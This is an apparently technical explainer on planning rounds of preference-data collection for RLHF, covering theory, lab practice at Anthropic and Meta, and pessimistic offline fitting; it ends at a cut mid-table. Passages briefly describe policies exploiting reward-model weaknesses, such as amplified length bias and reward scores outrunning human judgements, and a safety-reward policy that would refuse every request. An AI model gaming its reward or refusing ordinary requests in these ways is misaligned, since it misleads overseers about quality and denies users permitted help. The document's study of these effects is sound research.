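# Batched and Hybrid Offline-Online Schedules for Collecting Preference Data

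## What a schedule for collecting comparisons must decide

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better one. This judgement is called a comparison, or preference label. Raters compare responses because it is easier than giving each one an absolute score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

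A chapter on preference data from the publisher Manning explains that collection is expensive and complex to run, and that it requires judgements on responses from the model being trained. Comparisons go out of date as training changes the model, because they judge responses from an earlier version. Developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds, or batches. They choose all the pairs in a round before seeing any of its judgements, and the model changes only between rounds. A schedule sets how many rounds to run, how large to make them and what to ask in each.

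### From comparisons to a trained model

Most of the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and the chance that a rater prefers a to b depends only on the difference in reward:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is vague, B is correct but rambling, and C is correct and clear, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Raters then prefer B to A 57% of the time and C to A 65% of the time, so a single comparison carries little information. After 100 comparisons of A with B, the standard error of the observed share is five percentage points, not much smaller than B's seven-point edge over an even split.

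Very lopsided pairs are uninformative for the opposite reason: raters nearly all agree, so one more answer barely narrows the estimate of how large the difference is. The curvature constant, κ, measures how informative the least informative comparison can be. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets κ = 1 / (2 + exp(L) + exp(−L)), where L bounds the size of the reward parameters. With L = 1, κ is about 0.20, and with L = 5, about 0.007. κ matters for planning because it is in the denominator of many guarantees on how much data a learner needs.

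Developers usually fit a reward model, a language model that outputs a number, by choosing the parameters that make the observed comparison results most likely. They then train the policy, the language model that maps a prompt to a distribution over responses, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

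Maximising reward alone would be a mistake. Xiong and colleagues note that a policy which did nothing but maximise a "safety reward" would tend to refuse every request. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this training:

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) over those responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. A larger KL penalty η penalizes departures from π₀ more strongly. Some papers, including *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), write the penalty as 1/η, so their large η corresponds to a small one here.

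The best policy under this objective has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

π_opt(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Gibbs policy, η = 0.5 | Gibbs policy, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
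| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

At η = 0.5, the reference policy scores 0.350 on the objective and the Gibbs policy scores 0.396. A policy that always answered C would get the highest reward but score −0.351, because the penalty for never answering A or B outweighs the gain in reward.

Wu and colleagues use this form to show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response's probability can differ from its probability under the reference policy by at most a factor of exp(1/η) in either direction. The factor is about 7 for η = 0.5 and about 22,000 for η = 0.1. This matters for schedules because a heavy penalty keeps the policy near responses that the old comparisons already cover, while a light penalty lets it move to responses that raters have never been asked about.

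### The dueling bandit

The simplest mathematical model of learning from comparisons, the dueling bandit, leaves out language. It is a variation on the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and receives a noisy numerical reward. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each time and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the problem with a K × K table of probabilities q(i, j), the chance that option i beats option j. The closer q(i, j) is to one half, the more duels it takes to tell the two options apart.

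*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context that the learner sees before choosing a pair to compare. In its web search example, the context is the user and the query, and the pair is two candidate rankings of documents. Because the best option varies with the context, the goal is to find a policy, a rule that maps contexts to options. For a language model, the prompt is the context and the responses are the options. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same setting, with a finite set of responses and a preference probability for each pair in each context.

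Dudík and colleagues point out that a population's preferences can form a cycle even if every individual's are consistent, so there may be no best option that beats all others. They propose a randomised policy that wins or ties against every rival at least half the time, and such a policy always exists. The Bradley-Terry model assumes there are no cycles, because its rewards put the responses in a single order. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, regard this assumption as a major limitation. It is still common in work on rounds, and a planner who relies on a Bradley-Terry guarantee should at least check the collected answers for cycles.

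### The protocol

Xiong and colleagues formalise collection in rounds as batch hybrid learning. N is the total number of new comparisons, B is the number of rounds, m is the number of comparisons in each round, and n_off is the size of the existing dataset.

1. Start with an offline dataset of n_off comparisons, or with none.
2. Fit the reward to all comparisons collected so far, and fix a pair of policies for the coming round.
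3. Draw m prompts, sample one response from each policy for every prompt, and send the m pairs to raters.
4. Add the m answers to the pool.
5. Return to step 2 until B rounds are complete, so that N = m × B.
6. Test the policies from the different rounds on a validation set and keep the best.

Within a round, nothing changes in response to the rater's answers, so the verdict on the tenth pair cannot affect the thousandth. The two policies can also differ from each other, and Xiong and colleagues give them separate jobs. The main agent is the best policy that the data so far support, and it is the one they mean to keep. The other policy's job is to provide an informative opponent, and its own quality does not matter.

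### A scale of adaptivity

A schedule's adaptivity is how often it can use earlier answers to change which responses are compared, measured by the number of rounds.

| Mode | Offline dataset | Rounds of new comparisons | Policy behind the responses changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | yes | none | never |
| Batched | no | a few | after every m comparisons |
| Hybrid | yes | one or more | after every m comparisons, usually from a warm start |
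| Fully online | optional | close to N | after each comparison or very small group |

A warm start means beginning the new collection from a model already fitted to the offline dataset. Strictly speaking, hybrid learning means only that the learner starts with offline data and then collects more. It can use any number of rounds from one up, though in practice it usually uses a few large ones.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three of these schedules. The offline schedule draws all response pairs from the starting model and trains once. The periodic schedule replaces the model that generates responses after every 400 groups of 64 comparisons, so m = 25,600 and a budget of 200,000 comparisons covers just under eight rounds. The online schedule updates the model after each group of 64, or about 3,100 times over the same budget.

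"Batch" can mean either a training minibatch or a collection round. A minibatch is the small set of examples used for one gradient step, and a developer can train on the same data in minibatches repeatedly without asking raters for more comparisons. A collection round gathers a whole dataset. In what Rosset and colleagues call batched on-policy learning, each round gathers far more data than a minibatch holds, and training may then make several passes over it. In the periodic version of Asghari and colleagues, one round holds 400 minibatches. Their online version has one minibatch per round.

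The meaning of "online" is also unsettled. Xiong and colleagues use the word for any training that sends new questions to raters, even if only once a week, as some laboratories have done. They call training against a fixed reward model offline, however many new responses the policy generates, because no human judges those responses.

### Why rounds cost something

Asghari and colleagues report that results improve as the response-generating model is replaced more often, but more frequent rounds can also require more computation. Their periodic version retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points each round, using all the comparisons collected so far. With B rounds of m comparisons each and N comparisons in total, round k processes k × m comparisons, and the full schedule processes N × (B + 1) / 2 if each round makes a single pass over its data. Collecting 204,800 comparisons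 in eight rounds of 25,600 therefore means processing about 920,000, while sixteen rounds of 12,800 means processing about 1.74 million. The online version avoids this reprocessing by updating incrementally.

Reducing computation still leaves the work of managing raters and deploying models. Asghari and colleagues used a simulated rater, a large reward model that answers at once. Human raters need a queue of work, and a model that serves them live responses needs hosting and some assurance that it will not produce anything unacceptable. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) argue that developers have to validate each new policy before it collects data, because safety methods often lose their guarantees when used with neural networks. They coined the term deployment efficiency for the number of distinct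 policies that collect data during learning. A learner that deploys few policies is deployment-efficient even if each one gathers many samples, whereas sample efficiency depends on the total number of samples.

A method that needs fewer samples can need far more deployments. In simulated robot-control tasks, Matsushima and colleagues learned successful policies with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 samples each. SAC, a standard online algorithm, needed far fewer samples but changed its policy after every one, so it required 100,000 to 500,000 deployments.

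*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea as deployment complexity. An algorithm has deployment complexity K if, with high probability, it returns a nearly optimal policy after K deployments, with the number of samples per deployment fixed in advance and at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Without the cap on samples, one huge deployment of random behaviour would reveal everything, and the count would be meaningless. Fixing the size in advance also distinguishes this problem from older work on "low switching cost", in which an algorithm may change policy at any time as long as it does so rarely. A laboratory that has booked raters for a set period cannot easily use that freedom.

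Huang and colleagues also proved that the number of deployments must grow with the number of successive decisions in a task, up to a logarithmic factor. For example, a learner cannot explore the fifth stage of a medical treatment before it has a policy that gets patients through the fourth. Ordinary comparisons judge each response as a whole, which makes it a single stage, so this limit does not arise. It could apply to long conversations or to agents that act over many steps.

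### Regret and the suboptimality gap

The suboptimality gap of a policy π is J(π_opt) − J(π), the amount by which it falls short of the best policy under the training objective J. For the KL-penalised objective, the gap equals η · KL(π ‖ π_opt), which follows from a lemma of Xiong and colleagues. In the three-response example at η = 0.5, the reference policy has a gap of 0.046. Regret is the sum, over all comparisons, of the gaps of the policies used to collect them. Collecting ten thousand comparisons with responses from that reference policy gives a regret of about 456.

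Definitions of regret differ on whose shortfall to count. Wu and colleagues count only the learned policy's shortfall and ignore that of the opponent drawn from the reference policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that the common choice in dueling bandits is to average the shortfalls of both options, each measured as the best option's winning margin over it. By that measure, comparing A with B in the example gives a regret of 0.11, while comparing C with itself gives no regret but also no information. A learner that minimises regret therefore has a reason to stop making useful comparisons, which is sensible only if the trial responses matter in themselves.

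Poor responses during collection matter in a live product, where customers see them. A paid rater charges the same fee whether the two responses are excellent or clumsy, and the developer keeps only the final model. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this setting pure exploration, where every comparison costs the same. Suppose one schedule ends with a gap of 0.002 and a regret of 456, and another with a gap of 0.004 and a regret of 150. The first is better with paid raters, but it may well not be with customers.

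A planner can still use results about regret, because regret divided by N is the average gap of the policies used, so a policy picked at random from them has that gap on average. However, this conversion is loose. Huang and colleagues show that when it is applied to low-switching algorithms, the number of deployments depends on the accuracy required, a dependence their own guarantee avoids.

### The planner's decisions

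Suppose that η = 0.1 and that the old dataset contains many comparisons of A with B and none involving C. The reward of C is then anyone's guess. If the fitted model happens to put it at 0.2, level with A, the resulting policy answers B 90% of the time and C 1.5% of the time, and its gap is 0.185. The reference policy's gap is 0.235, so training on a large dataset has recovered only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Whether the old data suffice depends on which responses they cover and hardly at all on how many comparisons they contain. (A cautious fit, which marks down responses with thin support, would not help here, since C is the response worth finding.)

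The same example shows why the choice of what to compare next matters. If both responses in every pair come from the fitted policy, about 29 of the next 1,000 comparisons will be between C and another response. If one response in each pair comes from the reference policy instead, about 112 will. A planner who knew that C was the uncertain one could include it in every pair.

The developer must also choose whether to pool the old and new comparisons, weight them differently or drop part of the old set. With a million old comparisons and a first round of 5,000, the new answers make up about half a percent of the pool. They may still decide the outcome if they concern responses that the old data doesn't cover. But where the two sets overlap and the old raters followed different instructions, the old answers will outweigh the new ones. One of the guarantees that Xiong and colleagues prove for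 hybrid learning assumes that the offline dataset is roughly the same size as the new collection.

For a fixed budget, the number of rounds determines their average size. A budget of 20,000 comparisons allows four rounds of 5,000 or twenty of 1,000. More rounds give more chances to base later questions on earlier answers, but each round adds retraining, a check and a wait. Rounds can differ in size, although a fixed size is easier to staff.

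A schedule must also specify when to stop. The protocol of Xiong and colleagues fixes B beforehand and picks the best policy at the end, whereas a pure-exploration learner stops once the confidence in its answer is high enough. A developer without a reliable measure of confidence will probably watch each new model's win rate against a baseline, which is noisy. With one human verdict on each of 1,000 test prompts, the standard error near an even split is 1.6 percentage points, so a round that raised the win rate by one point would be hard to distinguish from a round that had no effect.

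## How laboratories have run collection in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, retrained an assistant on fresh comparisons about once a week. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger weekly programme at Meta. Either company may work quite differently today, but the accounts remain useful because they give the sizes of the rounds and the sources of the response pairs.

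### One cycle, from retraining to the next labels

Anthropic gathered about 140,000 comparisons before its models had any reinforcement learning. Some 96,000 were judgements of helpfulness. The other 44,000 came from red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful replies and mark the more harmful of two. The weekly cycle then ran for about five weeks:

1. The team pooled all its comparisons, old and new.
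2. It trained new reward models on the pool, usually in a single pass over the data.
3. It trained new policies to score well on those reward models. The KL penalty was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have dropped it.
4. It put several policies into a chat interface at once, including snapshots from different points in training and from different weeks.
5. Workers wrote a message, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and carried on the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.
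6. The team discarded comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, added the rest to the pool and started again.

Bai and colleagues call this online training, but they trained new models in each cycle instead of updating the previous ones. Under the protocol above, it is hybrid learning in a few rounds. The weekly phase produced 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. If these were spread evenly, each week produced 4,400 comparisons from about 1,100 conversations and added less than 5% to the helpfulness data.

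Meta followed the same order for Llama 2 but retrained the policy less often than it received new labels. Annotators delivered fourteen weekly batches of comparisons, while the team produced five main versions of the trained policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. If a round ends only when the policy generating the responses changes, Llama 2 had perhaps five or six rounds, each covering two or three weeks of labelling.

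Computing time does not explain that pace. For the later versions, Meta's team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each PPO iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and the team ran 200 to 400 of them, for a total of 18 to 37 hours. Retraining the reward model, generating samples and checking the result took additional time.

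### How large the rounds were

Meta's first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and its fourteenth contained 249,356, about 45 times as many. The first seven batches make up a fifth of the 1,418,091 comparisons, and the last three make up 45%. Meta's researchers attribute the growth to new annotators joining and existing ones working faster, so staffing seems to have determined the round sizes.

Anthropic collected about 86% of its comparisons before it deployed its first RLHF policy, whereas Meta collected nearly half of its comparisons in the last three weeks, on responses from its best models. Anthropic's workers made 86,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model, then another 54,000 in a second phase, which used a reward model to pick better responses. Weekly rounds of a few thousand comparisons followed.

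Early comparisons go out of date, so a small first round wastes little of the budget, and it can still produce a reward model good enough to improve the next round's responses. But neither company ran the same budget in the other order, so their records don't show which order is better.

Meta also asked annotators to begin with fairly simple prompts and move towards harder ones, and it collected longer conversations as the programme went on. The average example grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Each comparison in the last batch therefore required nearly twice as much reading, and a budget counted only in comparisons would not have reflected the extra reading.

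*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and new example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses.

### Where the pairs came from

At first Anthropic offered its workers only one model, a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like a plain language model prompted with sample dialogues. In the second phase it added rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several replies, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the first comparisons picked the best. This let the early labels influence the next responses before Anthropic had trained a new policy. It also slowed the replies. Workers reported the delay, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

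Once RLHF policies were available, the main worry was that their responses would be too similar. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's responses, and a reward model learns little from comparing two near-identical replies. Anthropic deployed several snapshots at once to increase variety. Meta drew the two responses from different model variants and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. For Llama 3, it again used two different models for each prompt, and it trained the models on different mixtures of data so that some were stronger in areas such as code.

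Some Llama 3 annotators also edited the response they had chosen, producing a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. This ranking gives three comparisons, two of which include text that no model produced. The edit can give the learner a better answer than any of the current policies would have produced.

Both companies say they made these choices partly for variety. Seeking variety is a weaker aim than choosing the pair that would most reduce uncertainty in the reward, but it doesn't require estimating that uncertainty.

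### What happened to the older comparisons

Xiong and colleagues put Llama 2's data at about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. Meta's own table agrees. The seven open-source datasets that it lists add up to 1,502,812 comparisons, against 1,418,091 from Meta's annotators. (The rows sum to about 1,600 more than the total printed beneath them, which makes no practical difference.)

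StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 1,038,480 of the open-source comparisons, or 69%. Anthropic's published data supplied another 166,353, so Meta's offline dataset included comparisons from another company's collection programme. All the open-source datasets except Anthropic's consisted of single exchanges, while Meta's own conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

Meta used the open-source comparisons to train its first reward models while its own labels were still arriving. Its researchers kept these comparisons later, even though the reward model only needed to judge responses from Llama 2-Chat. They saw no harm from the comparisons in their experiments and thought the extra variety might stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

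Meta mixed the data differently for its two reward models. The helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts sampled from Meta's safety data and the open-source sets. The safety reward model trained mostly on Meta's safety data and Anthropic's red-teaming data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mixture. The ratio of 1.5 million to 1.4 million therefore describes the data Meta had available, not the proportions used to train either model.

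Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version of the policy only on responses that the previous version had generated and the reward model had scored highly. Most abilities improved, but V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming verse. Meta's team then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. A reward model had chosen these responses, so the fix required no new human comparisons.

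For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

Anthropic's results show how far a policy can drift from its old data. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, read one of Anthropic's plots as showing that RLHF made the policy's responses more probable than under the starting model by an average factor of more than exp(25), or about 72 billion. They conclude that a dataset collected beforehand is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy. The factor applies to a whole response, so over 250 tokens it amounts to a rise of only about 10% in the probability of each token. A reward model may well score such responses correctly even if its training data contains nothing quite like them, so the factor is a better measure of distance from the old data than of error.

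### What the teams measured between rounds

Anthropic had workers chat with two models at once and converted the win rates into chess-style Elo scores. A one-point difference in reward-model score should correspond to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. The policies improved during training, but not by the amounts the reward model had predicted. The team could detect the mismatch only because it kept collecting human comparisons.

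In another check, which needed no new labels, Bai and colleagues split their earlier comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and also scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. A planner could treat that point as a signal to stop training and collect the next round. The signal would probably come late, because two models built in the same way from similar data can share the same mistakes.

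Anthropic's final reward model picked the human-preferred response in 74% of held-out comparisons from the first phase, 70% from the rejection-sampling phase and 67% from the weekly rounds. The later pairs were harder because both responses were better. Bai and colleagues caution that their workforce changed during the project and probably improved, so it is hard to credit all the progress to the weekly updates. However, in an experiment with equal-sized datasets, the data that included later rounds also gave better results.

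Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. Its final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness test comparisons overall, 80.7% of those where the annotator had called one response "significantly better", and 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible. Near-ties became much more common as the policies improved, so average accuracy on fresh batches could stay flat or fall while the reward model was getting better. A planner who watched only the average might stop collecting too early. Comparing accuracy within each level of preference strength avoids this problem.

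Meta's team first compared candidate policies by their scores from the latest reward model, because this cost less than human evaluation, which it saved for major versions. It also scored the policies with a separate reward model trained on the open-source comparisons, to check whether the main one had drifted from human preferences, and had found no drift by the time of publication. An offline dataset can thus serve as an independent check even when a planner no longer trusts it for training.

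The final model's win rate against ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, depended on the evaluator. It was highest under Meta's own reward models and lower, though still above 60%, under GPT-4. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, gave the largest model 36% wins and 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the prompts on which they had a preference.

Meta also did some of its testing during collection, by drawing responses from both the new policy and the previous one in the next labelling round. Ordinary comparisons then showed whether the new version had regressed. This can be very precise at Meta's scale, because 10,000 such pairs give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points on the win rate, compared with 1.6 points for the 1,000 prompts considered earlier.

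### Replacing the raters with a model

Academic and open-source groups could rarely afford weekly human labels, so they copied the schedule but replaced the human raters. Dong and colleagues at Salesforce and the University of Illinois used a reward model they had trained on a broad collection of open preference datasets. Their policy started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model that they had fine-tuned on example answers but not on comparisons.

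The team ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the current policy wrote several responses (8 in one passage of the paper and 16 in another), half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model ranked them, and the team paired the best with the worst. The team dropped pairs of identical responses, so each round yielded at most 20,000 comparisons.

After each round, Dong and colleagues ran DPO for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with η = 0.1 and the starting model as the reference policy throughout. Whereas Anthropic had trained afresh each time, they continued from the previous round's model, and they report that this halved the training time without hurting performance.

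Their final model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for a single pass of DPO and 10.2% for the starting model. The benchmark measures win rates judged by a GPT model, and these scores are corrected for response length. The choice of labeller mattered at least as much as the rounds did. With another open reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the labeller, the same procedure scored 20.7%, below the single-pass baseline. With different judge settings, the main model scored 37.2%.

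Repeated rounds also magnified the reward model's slight bias towards long answers, and the policy's responses grew much longer. A length penalty, applied when ranking the responses, cut their average length from 656 to 382 on one benchmark. Human raters can have the same bias, but fresh human labels give a team some chance of noticing it. Here no human judgements were added after the reward model was trained, so later rounds could teach the policy more about the reward model but nothing more about people. Dong and colleagues expect such training to help anyway, because they think reward models usually generalise better than policies.

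Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, used GPT-4 as the labeller, with no separate reward model. In each round of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the current policy writes several responses to every prompt and GPT-4 writes one. GPT-4 then compares the responses, and the algorithm keeps only pairs with a clear gap in win rate. The next policy trains only on the new pairs. Its reference policy is the policy from the previous round, whereas Dong and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed.

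Moving the anchor gives a guarantee of progress from one round to the next. The target for a round is the policy π that maximises

P(π beats π_t) − η · KL(π ‖ π_t),

where π_t is the current policy and η weighs the distance from it. Keeping π_t scores exactly 0.5, because a policy wins half its comparisons against itself and the divergence is zero. The best policy must score at least as much, so it beats π_t with a probability of at least 0.5 + η · KL. With η = 0.1 and a divergence of 0.2, the guaranteed win rate is 52%.

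Rosset and colleagues use this argument to support large rounds, since a single gradient step may fall well short of the target while training on a full dataset can come close. But the guarantee covers only consecutive policies. Their method allows for cyclic preferences, so the tenth policy could in principle lose to the first. In practice they return whichever policy does best on validation data.

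Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%. Part of that gain may reflect similar biases in the labeller and the benchmark's judge, since both were GPT models.

### What developers still disclose

Anthropic no longer publishes the size of its preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build and document their models, found no figure for any Anthropic model after the 2022 paper, and nothing further about how the company selects prompts. For Claude 2, it found only a remark that the data included some human feedback in languages other than English. The survey also mistakenly states that the 2022 paper does not give its volume, but that paper lists counts for each phase, which add up to 162,000. Meta was more open for longer, and its 2024 account of Llama 3 still gives the number of rounds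 and the rule for pairing responses.

The table sets the programmes side by side; a dash means that there is no figure to report.

| System | Rounds | Comparisons per round | Starting dataset | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Two long phases, then weekly updates for about five weeks | 86,000, then 54,000, then about 4,400 a week on average | None at the outset; 140,000 before the weekly updates | Crowdworkers |
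| Llama 2, 2023 | 14 weekly batches, 5 main policy versions | 5,561 rising to 249,356 | About 1.5 million open-source comparisons | Human annotators |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 6 | — | — | Human annotators |
| RLHF Workflow, 2024 | 3 | Up to 20,000 | None for the policy; open preference data for the reward model | Reward model |
| Direct Nash Optimization, 2024 | Set by the developer | A full dataset of prompts, with only clear-cut pairs kept | Optional | GPT-4 |

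## Judging the existing dataset and fitting a cautious policy to it

A developer who starts with a large borrowed dataset, as Meta did for Llama 2, can work out how much can be learned from it before paying for new data. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of offline learning to limited coverage and to a mismatch between the data and the policy the learner is trying to find. The uncertainty width measures both.

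### From comparisons to an uncertainty width

The calculation represents each response by a feature vector φ(x, a) of d numbers and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a). In a neural reward model, the last layer's activations can serve as features, because the model's score is usually a linear function of them. The guarantees of Xiong and colleagues assume feature vectors of length at most 1 and a weight vector θ of length at most L.

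A comparison of a with b carries information only about the difference in their rewards, and so only along the direction z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). Adding up these directions over the offline dataset gives its covariance matrix:

Σ_off = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive regularisation constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty width of any direction z is then

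width(z) = √(zᵀ Σ_off⁻¹ z).

To see why this measures uncertainty, take two candidate weight vectors, θ and θ′. Their total disagreement on the old comparisons is D, where

D² = λ‖θ − θ′‖² + Σᵢ ((θ − θ′) · zᵢ)² = (θ − θ′)ᵀ Σ_off (θ − θ′).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits their disagreement about a new comparison to |(θ − θ′) · z| ≤ D × width(z). Now let θ be the fitted weights and θ′ the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, D is at most

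β = C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / κ² + λL²),

where C is a constant that the theory leaves unspecified and κ is the curvature constant. The fitted reward difference along z is therefore wrong by at most β × width(z), and β is the width multiplier. The raters' verdicts do not enter Σ_off at all. A developer can compute every width from the pairs alone.

Suppose a prompt has a baseline response with features (0, 0), a response 1 with features (1, 0) and a response 2 with features (0, 1). The dataset holds 900 comparisons of response 1 with the baseline and none involving response 2. With λ = 1, the covariance matrix has 901 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The width is 1/√901, or 0.033, along direction 1 and 1 along direction 2. Another 900 comparisons of response 1 with the baseline would reduce the first width to 0.024 and leave the second unchanged, whereas three comparisons of response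 2 with the baseline would halve the second.

Large datasets are bound to be repetitive in this sense. A lemma that Xiong and colleagues use limits how many comparisons can have a large width when they join the dataset. With 1,000 features, λ = 1 and directions of length at most 1, no more than about 23,000 comparisons can have a width above 0.5 when they join, whatever their order. Most of a million comparisons must therefore refine directions that earlier ones already covered.

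### Why the plain fit misleads

In the example, maximum likelihood estimates a reward of 0.5 for response 1, which corresponds to raters preferring it to the baseline about 62% of the time. For response 2, every reward fits the raters' answers equally well, so the estimate depends on the starting point of the fit or on what a neural network extrapolates from other prompts. Suppose the estimate is 0.8.

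With η = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability, the Gibbs policy then favours response 2 by exp((0.8 − 0.5) / 0.1), or about 20 to 1. It chooses response 2 about 95% of the time, even though the dataset has 900 comparisons involving response 1.

Xiong and colleagues split the suboptimality gap of a fitted policy π̂, trained on an estimated reward r̂, into three terms:

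J(π_opt) − J(π̂) = E_opt[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − η · KL(π_opt ‖ π̂).

E_opt averages over the responses of the best policy and E_π̂ over those of the fitted one. The middle term makes the gap large, because training steers π̂ towards responses whose rewards the fit has overestimated. If response 2's true reward is 0.3, the three terms are −0.060, 0.476 and −0.233, and the gap is 0.184. The plain fit scores 0.259 on the training objective, compared with 0.400 for the reference policy, so training has made the model worse.

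DPO skips the reward model but has the same problem. Xiong and colleagues find that even with unlimited data, DPO fixes only the relative probabilities of responses that the data contain. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, given endless comparisons of A with B, DPO would make B ten times as likely as A, but C's probability could take any value. DPO reaches the best policy only if the data include every response that the best policy can give.

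### Subtracting the width

Pessimism lowers each estimate by as much as it could plausibly be too high. Xiong and colleagues build it into an offline algorithm called Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF):

1. Fit the reward r_MLE to the offline dataset by maximum likelihood.
2. Choose a reference vector ν, the point in feature space from which to measure widths. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a single response has no width of its own.
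3. Train the policy with either a whole-policy penalty or a per-response penalty.

The whole-policy penalty (Option I in the paper) looks at the policy's average features and picks the π that maximises

E[r_MLE(x, a)] − β · width(E[φ(x, a)] − ν) − η · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The per-response penalty (Option II) corrects the reward of each response separately,

r̂(x, a) = r_MLE(x, a) − β · width(φ(x, a) − ν),

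and outputs the Gibbs policy for r̂.

Theorem 1 of the paper covers both. Let π be any policy in the class that the learner considers, the best one included. With probability at least 1 − δ, the whole-policy penalty gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β · width(E_π[φ(x, a)] − ν),

and the per-response penalty gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β · E_π[width(φ(x, a) − ν)] − η · KL(π ‖ π̂).

Both bounds depend on how well the data cover π, not π̂. This is because, when r̂ errs only on the low side, the middle term in the split of the gap cannot be positive, and the first term is at most twice the penalty, averaged over the responses of π. The dataset therefore needs to contain information about the rewards of one good policy's responses, but it needs none about the bad ones.

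The whole-policy bound has the smaller width term because it averages the features before measuring their width. By Jensen's inequality, the width of an average is never more than the average of the widths. In the example, if response 2's true reward is 0.3, the best policy gives response 1 with probability 0.88. With β = 0.5 and the baseline as ν, the whole-policy bound on the gap is 0.12 and the per-response bound is 0.15.

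The whole-policy version is harder to run because its penalty depends on the policy's average over all prompts, so individual responses have no penalised scores to give a standard algorithm. The per-response version yields an ordinary reward function, which Xiong and colleagues note can be used directly in PPO.

### The example with pessimism

With β = 0.5 and the baseline as ν, the per-response penalty lowers response 1 from 0.5 to 0.483 and response 2 from 0.8 to 0.3. The Gibbs policy then favours response 1 by about 6 to 1, and the whole-policy penalty gives almost the same odds.

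This result depends on the choice of ν. Xiong and colleagues say that ν is typically the average feature vector of some available policy, such as the reference policy. Here that average is (0.5, 0.5), and the two responses lie on opposite sides of it, equally far away along the same poorly covered direction. Both get a penalty of 0.25, so the penalties cancel and the policy again favors response 2 by 20 to 1. The whole-policy penalty works much better with this ν. It leaves the reference policy unchanged, because any step towards response 2 increases the width by more than it increases the estimated reward.

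| Fit | Chance of response 2 | Gap if its true reward is 0.3 | Gap if its true reward is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
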